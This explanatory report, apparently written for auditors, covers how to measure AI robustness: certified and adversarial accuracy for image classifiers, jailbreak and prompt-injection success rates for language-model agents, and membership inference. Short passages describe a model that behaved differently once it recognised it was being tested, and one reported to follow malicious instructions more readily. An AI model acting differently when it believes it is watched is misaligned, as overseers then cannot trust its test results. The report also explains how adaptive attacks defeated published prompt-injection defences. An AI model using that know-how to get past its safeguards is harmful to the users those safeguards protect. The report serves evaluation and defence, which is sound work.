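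In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63%, an apparent record, for a classifier with random internal states, using a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. When they tested the classifier on altered pictures made with a different, undefended network, its accuracy fell to 70.59%, so its true robust accuracy on the test can't be higher than that. The attack made without access to the model lowered accuracy more than the one made with full access, which is one of the five warning signs. They accept that stronger adaptive attacks could lower the figure further.

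Bunzel, a recent critic of RobustBench's rankings, argues that robustness papers rarely show how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). On the main CIFAR-10 list, robust models' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, and the most robust model makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Those mistakes will matter more to many customers than attacks will.

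*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) objects that the entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data. These differences make it hard to tell which training method caused an improvement, but that matters less to an auditor judging one finished product.

The choice of norm is a more serious problem for auditors, because a model that does well under one norm can fail worse under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) therefore tests ten RobustBench models under three norms. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that changes only a few pixels. On two models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, it was significantly stronger than the existing combination of such attacks, which lowered the upper bounds on the models' robust accuracy.

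### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids the problem of undiscovered attacks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, can provide one for almost any classifier. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and takes the most common answer as the output.

Suppose that this answer has a probability of at least p under the noise, where p is more than one half. No change with an ℓ2 size below

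R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the output. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions largely overlap. In the worst case, a change of size r lowers the probability of the winning answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This probability falls to one half when r equals R, so the same answer wins for any smaller change.

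Testers estimate p from a sample of noisy copies and use the lower end of a confidence interval. If 919 of 1,000 copies give the same answer, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 90%. Testers usually choose a confidence level above 95%, because they issue a separate certificate for each picture and some would otherwise be wrong. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, which tends to reduce p.

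A certificate and an attack result give a valid range for robust accuracy only if they concern the same classifier, norm and ε. Smoothing certifies only the version of the classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, not the original classifier. The norms are also easy to confuse. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers such a change only up to just under 3/255 per value.

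*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" against certified defences. The attack makes changes that exceed the certified limit but are still hard for people to notice. The certificate remains mathematically correct, but an auditor would be wrong to treat it as protection against every unnoticeable change.

### Noise, blur and changed populations

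Most changes to a classifier's inputs are not caused by an attacker. Cameras produce noise and blur, the weather changes, and a product may reach people who differ from those in its training data. Owotogbe and colleagues call resistance to these changes non-adversarial robustness. It requires a claim and tests separate from those for adversarial robustness.

ImageNet-C is a well-known test that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, to photographs from the ImageNet collection at five levels of severity. Testers usually report an average, which can hide a serious weakness. If a classifier scores 80% on 14 kinds of corruption and 35% on fog, its average is still 77%, so an operator of roadside cameras needs to see the fog score too.

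Passing a noise test does not show that a classifier will withstand attacks, because random noise rarely matches the particular pattern that causes a mistake. It is also unsafe to assume that a classifier that withstands attacks will withstand noise. Habibi and colleagues' classifier did best among four models under both AutoAttack and Gaussian noise, but this comparison covers few models and only one kind of corruption.

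A perturbation size ε cannot describe a change in population. If a hospital wants to use a skin cancer classifier on patients from another region, the tester needs labelled pictures of those patients. The tester should report results separately for each site or group, with a confidence interval for each. If the new set contains 50 melanomas and the classifier detects 40, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Populations can also change after deployment, which the dashboard should track.

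### Small changes and real threats

Whether robust accuracy describes a real danger depends on the threat model. Small pixel changes are a reasonable model of how someone might try to get a banned picture past a website's automatic filter. The uploader controls the file and wants other people to see the picture clearly, so the changes have to be hard to notice.

Other attackers have fewer restrictions. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't need to hide it, but the sticker has to work from several distances and angles. Someone disguising malware has to keep the program working, but the number of altered bytes may not matter. If nobody benefits from a wrong answer, as with many medical images, noise and patients unlike those in the training data are probably a greater concern than attacks.

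Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Most tests assume that the attacker has the model's weights, but many real attackers do not. In the 2017 tests by Mądry and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 46% against attackers with full access and about 64% against attackers who had to prepare the images on another model.

Testing small changes is still useful because it exposes fragile models. If a change too small for a person to notice reverses the classifier's answer, the classifier must be relying on details that have little to do with the subject of the picture. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so low robust accuracy is a good reason to doubt a broader claim of security.

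High robust accuracy gives much less support to such a claim. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that the protection from adversarial training does not carry over to other threat models. No current defence protects satisfactorily against the full range of attacks on deployed systems that process both images and text.

Robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limits (ε) also does little to distinguish between models without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all such models to below 10%. Cinà and colleagues favour a curve that shows accuracy over a range of ε. An auditor can then see whether a classifier that scores zero at 8/255 already fails at 1/255.

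### What an entry must state

The table shows a complete robust-accuracy entry for the invented classifier with 1,000 test pictures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Upload filter, classifier version 3.2 |
| Test data | 1,000 pictures, drawn at random from customer uploads |
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% (95% interval 92.4% to 95.3%) |
| Permitted changes | ℓ∞ norm, ε = 4/255 |
| Attacker's access | Full knowledge of the weights and the defence |
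| Attacks | All four parts of AutoAttack, original code; adaptive attack by an outside team over three weeks |
| Accuracy under attack | 54.0% of all pictures (50.9% to 57.1%); upper bound |
| Certified accuracy | 41.0% of all pictures (38.0% to 44.1%); lower bound |
| Signs of gradient masking | None of the five |
| Date of the test | October 2026 |

The date matters because a later attack may lower the upper bound. With this entry, an auditor could accept a claim that robust accuracy is at least 35% and reject a claim that it is at least 60%. A claim of at least 50% would remain unproven, even though the classifier scored 54% under attack. Without the certified figure, the auditor could still reject the 60% claim but could not verify any minimum.

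## Attack success rates of language models and agents

Auditors of language models usually receive an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a person or a program judged successful. They receive this rate because an attacker can write any message, and testers cannot try them all. Testers of image classifiers can limit how much an attacker may change each picture and search within that limit, but language models have no equivalent limit.

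Most published attack success rates concern jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model handles for the user. The usual target is an agent, a language model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for instance by stealing or deleting their files. A model may resist one kind of attack better than the other, so an auditor needs a separate claim and test for each.

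### Attempts and goals

Testers use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals reached at least once. Suppose a tester chooses five harmful goals and makes ten attempts at each. Four attempts succeed for the first goal, one succeeds for the second, and none succeed for the other three. The attack success rate is 10% by attempt (5 of 50) and 40% by goal (2 of 5).

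ASR@k removes the ambiguity. It allows k attempts per goal and counts a goal as reached if at least one attempt works. Here ASR@10 is 40%, and the best estimate of ASR@1 is 10%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The right k for ASR@k depends on the threat model. Someone who plants one injection on a public web page gets roughly one attempt at each agent that visits, so ASR@1 describes the share of those agents at risk. Someone who can keep writing to one company's agent can try repeatedly, so k should be the number of attempts they can make before anybody notices.

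### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, in the same way that a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. Three things define the quantity it estimates:

- the success criteria, which specify the responses that count as harmful;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests that matter and how often each comes up;
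- the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources, the number of attempts and the system's settings.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be validly compared if the quantities they measure are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each test measures its own quantity accurately. In well-known jailbreak studies, Chouldechova and colleagues found comparisons that lack conceptual coherence, much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

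One study tested two methods on Meta's Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request for the first method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one response per request for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will be harmful. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore poor evidence that the first method is better.

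Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending Llama 2 a published set of 160 requests without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, which makes the output more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two evaluations used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that method's success may have come from repetition. A provider that reports ASR@k for a sophisticated attack should also report it for the plain request repeated k times.

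Some of the goals in the same 160 requests were also flawed. The requests were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one only asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model can therefore get a high ASR on such a test by answering permitted questions.

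### Judging success

Testers often generate thousands of responses, so they usually automate the judging with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or another language model given written instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

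Wan and colleagues attacked two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with the same 520 harmful requests, then applied eight of these automated judges to the same responses. The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The table shows the two judges that disagreed most about which model was weaker, and a human annotator's labels.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
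| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels show little difference between the two models, but a tester who used only the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was safer, and one who used only OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found for Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator did not count, and 32 of those appear to be refusals. OpenAI Moderation scores a response without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can be scored as harmful.

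After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the models measured by OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant. The significance test does not account for mistaken flags, which produced most of that gap. OpenAI Moderation's overall success rate across both models was close to the annotator's, at 5.6% against 4.6%, because its two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. It flagged 58 responses, of which the annotator counted only 13 as successes, and it missed 35 other successes.

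Some of the disagreement comes from real differences over what counts as harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. The human labels reflect only one annotator's view, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as the truth. The ASR also depends on the cut-off used on a rating scale. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

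### Correcting for judge error

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the result. Let α be the true success rate. The judge flags real successes at its true positive rate (TPR) and failures at its false positive rate (FPR), so on average

observed ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

which gives

α = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

If the observed ASR is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also flags 3% of failures, then the true success rate α is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. In 1,000 attacks, the judge would flag about 21 of the 23 real successes and 29 of the 977 failures, so more than half of the reported successes would be false.

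The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the tester estimated the 3% FPR from 200 harmless responses, six of which the judge flagged, the 95% Wilson interval is 1.4% to 6.4%. At an FPR of 1.4%, the corrected success rate would be about 4.1%. Above 5%, the formula gives a negative rate, so false flags alone could explain the result. When attacks rarely succeed, testers therefore need to check many harmless responses by hand to estimate the FPR precisely enough.

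A judge's errors can also differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it flags too many responses from one system and too few from the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Similarly, judges in one study often classified a distinctive safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful. A provider should therefore report its judge's error rates separately for each system and each kind of attack.

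A judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate much more when each goal is attempted many times. Suppose no attack on a system succeeds, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of its responses, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false flag in 100 attempts at a goal is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, so the system's measured ASR@100 would be about 95%. When k is large, apparent successes therefore need a second check. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, checked them by hand. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) sent each one to five judge models and kept it only if at least four agreed. These checks remove false positives but cannot find successes that the first judge missed.

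### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

Even when successes are judged accurately, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacks used. Developers of defences often test them against a fixed collection of known attacks, or run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. The ASR was above 90% for most of them, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

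Their automated attacks work in rounds. A program proposes attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best ones to produce the next round. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The defences fall into four groups:

- Some add instructions to the prompt or mark the text that the model should trust. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, had an ASR as low as 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% under adaptive ones.
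- Others train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign went from 2% to 96%, and Circuit Breakers fell to every attack goal in the test.
- Filters are separate programs that try to detect attacks. Three out of four let through more than 90%, and the most resistant, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- A final group relies on a secret that the attacker is assumed not to know. For one of these, MELON, the ASR was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

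Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker a large amount of computing power, chose the method most likely to work against each defence, and used different benchmarks for different defences. Their attack success rates therefore do not predict how often real attacks will succeed or rank the defences. The rates do show that weak attacks had made fragile defences look strong, as gradient masking did with image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

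An auditor of an image classifier can ask for AutoAttack as a minimum, but no automated attack on text is similarly reliable. The well-known program GCG sends the model 256,000 queries to find a single short attack string, and expert humans routinely do better than such programs. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An auditor who receives a low ASR from an automated tool alone should ask whether skilled people have also tried to break the system, and how much they knew about its defences.

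### The effect of repeated attempts

Anthropic tests its Claude models against prompt injection with the help of Gray Swan, a security firm. On one Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The one-attempt figure alone would give a very different impression of the model than the 100-attempt figure.

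If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula for ASR@k would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attackers succeed quickly in the easy scenarios, so they spend their later attempts on the hard ones.

A simple invented mixture, in which 37% of scenarios are immune and each attempt at the others has a 7.5% chance of success, reproduces the results almost exactly. It gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The data would fit nearly as well if each attempt at the hard scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. This would raise ASR@100 by only 0.4 percentage points, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts per scenario would succeed in about 86% of scenarios. A curve measured up to 100 attempts cannot distinguish between these cases, so an auditor should not extend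 it much beyond the largest k tested.

### Variation between settings

The attack success rate for the same model can vary greatly between kinds of work. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, even over 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

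The previous model, Opus 4.5, had appeared much safer. Its system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that accompanies a new model, gave an attack success rate of 0% after 200 attempts in computer use when the model reasoned at length before acting. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and said it would develop stronger attacks. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two rates alone how much of the increase came from the new model and how much from any change in the attacks.

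Comparisons are safer when one document reports several models on the same test. The table shows results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning and without additional safeguards. "Attempts" is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and "scenarios" counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios | Opus 5: attempts | Opus 5: scenarios |
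|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Opus 5 does better in every row. Attacks on it succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but they succeeded at least once in about a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The computer-use rate of 0.54% represents 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. Because the average describes neither that scenario nor the 13 others, a provider should report success rates both per attempt and per scenario.

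Rankings also change between settings. Claude Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, where 0.45% of attempts against it succeeded, but much less robust in the browser, where the rate was 29.7%. Extended reasoning helped Opus 4.8 in coding, where attacks succeeded 17.44% of the time without it, but in the browser the rate was lower without it, at 17.8%. A claim about "Opus 4.8" that omits the setting and configuration could therefore be based on very different attack success rates.

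Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's preparation. In the coding test, Gray Swan's attack tool had practised on earlier models before testers used it against Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often. Anthropic notes that its tests favour the attacker in other respects, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and they risk detection with every attempt.

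With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 2.3% on the share in which these attackers would succeed within ten attempts. The result applies only to Anthropic's own software with those safeguards, which a browser agent built by another company on the same model may not have. It therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline The Decoder based on it, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

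### Comparisons between developers

Gray Swan built its newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition. Opus 5's system card reports the following rates.

| Model | ASR@15 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
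| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. Safeguards are therefore unlikely to explain Claude's lower rates. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is small, and 28 scenarios are probably too few to show which is more robust.

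The attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which is good evidence of progress because both models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts. The 63% rate for Opus 4.5 is not comparable, because it was measured over 100 attempts on an older benchmark, while the Opus 5 rate was measured over 15 attempts on a newer one. Anthropic has stopped reporting the older benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score. The newer benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so its rates measure resistance to known attacks and may understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

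Newer models have made these results partly out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from the same month, states that the model performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection test. But the card's summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused the smallest share of malicious requests among the models tested as agents. Audits should therefore keep claims about prompt injection separate from claims about misuse by the user.

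An auditor should not apply any of these rates to newer models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each model needs its own results from the setting where the customer will use it.

### Thousands of failed attempts

Public challenges seem to offer a more realistic test. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited Hacker News readers to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that it received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. According to Willison (2026), 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts by June, and none had obtained the secret.

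If these emails were independent draws from the attacks the agent will face, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.05% per email. Even at a rate of 0.05%, an attacker who sent 2,000 emails would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

The emails were not independent, however. One person sent 20 variations of the same idea in four minutes, while most people made a single attempt. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked like more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An agent in ordinary use would have less reason to be suspicious, so the later emails were an easier test than ordinary use would be. This kind of recognition also affects formal tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,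 2026) cites an Anthropic audit in which 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and acting on it.

A success rate averages over the attacks that people happened to send, but a determined attacker needs only one that works. Such an attacker can study the system, practise on a private copy and use whatever comes closest to succeeding. Irarrázaval thought that a patient person exchanging 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. VentureBeat cites a test of another model that supports this concern. In the security firm Promptfoo's evaluation of GPT-5.2, jailbreak success rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations with several turns.

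The challenge is still useful evidence that a capable model with simple instructions can withstand a large number of casual attacks by email. This result does not extend to other settings, since a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Willison was surprised by how well the agent had resisted the attacks, but still advised against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

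## Membership inference as a measure of privacy leakage

A privacy attack, unlike a jailbreak or prompt injection, can succeed without making the model misbehave, because the model's ordinary outputs may reveal something about its training records. The simplest is membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data.

Membership can be sensitive in itself, even though the attacker usually has the record already. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model on its patients' records to predict who will miss appointments. If an employer has a worker's medical details and finds that they were in the training data, the employer learns that the worker is a patient at the clinic. *Measuring Privacy Risks*, guidance from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, gives disease registries and lists of welfare recipients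 as similar cases. Membership in a training set of public web pages usually reveals much less. A privacy claim should therefore state whose records the developers used and what membership would reveal about those people.

Auditors also use membership inference as a general measure of leakage. If a model would behave the same way whether or not it was trained on a person's record, its outputs cannot reveal anything that depends on the record's inclusion.

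### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the test as a game. In an audit, it could work like this:

1. The provider draws records at random from a larger pool and trains the model on them.
2. The provider tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data (a member) or one from outside it (a non-member).
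3. The auditor receives the record, queries the model and computes a score, which should be higher for members.
4. If the score is above a chosen cut-off, the auditor answers "member".
5. The provider checks the answer against its list of training records.

Over thousands of rounds, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the auditor identified, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the auditor wrongly called members.

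### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if its loss is below a cut-off. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and the attack was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are so easy that any good classifier has a low loss on them, whether or not they were in its training data.

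Carlini and colleagues therefore developed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which allows for the difficulty of each record:

1. The auditor trains many shadow models, which imitate the real model, on random halves of a pool of similar records. Each record is in the training data of half the shadow models.
2. For the record in question, the auditor notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
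3. The auditor fits one bell curve to the values from shadow models trained with the record, and another to the values from those trained without it.
4. The auditor queries the real model and converts its probability in the same way.
5. The auditor divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. A high ratio is evidence of membership.

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, or log-odds of about 5, on each of two X-rays. A loss threshold would treat the two X-rays identically, but their likelihood ratios can differ. If one X-ray is unusual, the log-odds might centre on 4 in models trained with it and on 2 in models trained without it. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is e⁴, or about 55, in favour of membership. If the other X-ray is typical, the centres might be 5.2 and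 5.0. With the same standard deviation, the ratio is 0.98, which is no evidence of membership.

LiRA's computing time depends on how long the model takes to train. A CIFAR-10 classifier took six minutes, so 256 shadow models require about a day. The same shadow models can be used for every record in the pool. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the real model's value is unusually high for a non-member.

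### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attacker can determine with certainty whether 1% of people were in the training data, and guesses at random for everyone else. The attacker's accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than chance. Yet if the training data covers 10,000 patients, the attack exposes about 100 of them. Another attack with the same accuracy might have a 50.5% chance of being right about each person, and would expose nobody with any confidence.

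Carlini and colleagues found large differences of this kind between real attacks. The outlier attack in the table makes confident guesses only about unusual pictures. CIFAR-100 is a similar test set with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
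| Outlier attack | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The loss threshold classified 78% of examples correctly on CIFAR-100 but could not identify members with confidence. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%. In a test with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, a TPR of 8.4% at this FPR means the auditor correctly identified 2,100 members and mislabelled 25 non-members as members.

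Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the TPR against the FPR. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC has the same weakness as accuracy because it averages the TPR over all FPRs, including those too high to be useful to an attacker. GovTech Singapore's guidance equates an AUC of 0.5 with no risk, but an attack that identified 1% of members with certainty and did no better than guessing on the rest would have an AUC of 0.505.

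### Base rates

As with the melanoma classifier's alarms, the share of accusations that are right depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 1% are members, with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 1%. The attacker flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 5 of the 104 accusations, or about 5%, are right. In general, if π is the share of candidates who are members,

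precision = π × TPR ÷ ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ).

Precision is the share of accusations that are correct. If the FPR in the example were 0.1%, precision would rise to about 34%. It would also rise if the attacker could narrow down the candidates. If half the candidates were members, precision would be 83% even at the original FPR of 1%.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier evaluations for assuming that half the candidates are members, since the real share is usually much smaller. It recommends calculating precision for shares of 10% or less. Low precision makes it easier for a flagged person to deny being a member, but doesn't remove the privacy risk. In the example, a flagged person is about five times as likely to be a member as a random candidate, which may be enough for someone who can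 investigate further.

### Weak attacks understate leakage

A low TPR may mean that the model leaks little or that the attack was poor. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack matters. The paper's attack, EZ-MIA, applies to fine-tuned language models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller dataset.

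EZ-MIA relies on the observation that fine-tuning leaves its clearest traces where the model still makes mistakes. The attacker finds every token (a word or part of a word) in the text that the fine-tuned model fails to predict, and measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered that token's log-probability. The score is the total increase divided by the total decrease. A high score suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

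On the small, old language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, EZ-MIA had a true positive rate of 66.3% at a false positive rate of 1%. The best earlier method, SPV-MIA, had a true positive rate of 17.5% on the same model and data. An audit using SPV-MIA would have missed most of the leakage that EZ-MIA detected.

Other research from 2026 confirms that some attacks identify training data much better than others. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the losses of the fine-tuned and original models over short stretches of text instead of averaging over the whole text. Its average TPR at 1% FPR across eleven datasets was 14.6%, compared with 5.2% for the strongest of the earlier attacks.

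*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) tested eight attacks on a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on a public set of clinical notes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks' true positive rates ranged from 1.2% to 42.5%. SPV-MIA had the lowest rate, but it reached 13.3% on a different model fine-tuned on the same notes. An attack that works well in one setting can fail in another, so auditors should run several.

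If the test is sound, a measured true positive rate (TPR) is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, subject to sampling error. An upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model.

### Flawed tests overstate leakage

The membership game requires members and non-members to come from the same pool. If they differ in some way besides membership, an attacker can tell them apart without learning anything from the model. For example, if the members are a clinic's patients from 2023 and the non-members are its patients from 2026, a test may detect only changes in how doctors write notes.

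Many early membership inference tests of large language models were flawed because their members and non-members came from different periods. Developers rarely set aside a random sample of their training material, so researchers used dates to separate the two groups. WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and those from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested such benchmarks with "blind" attacks, which never query the model. On WikiMIA, a simple classifier using only each article's words had a true positive rate of 94.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published attack on the benchmark. Das and colleagues concluded that the existing evaluations could not be trusted.

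Removing duplicates can cause a similar problem. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes tests whose designers removed non-members that overlapped with the training data. If two rare documents in the training data are almost identical, the developers' own removal of duplicates leaves only one, whereas two such non-members both remain because neither overlaps with the training data. The two sets then have different mixtures of documents. In one such benchmark, a classifier based on word counts separated members from non-members with an AUC of up to 0.86.

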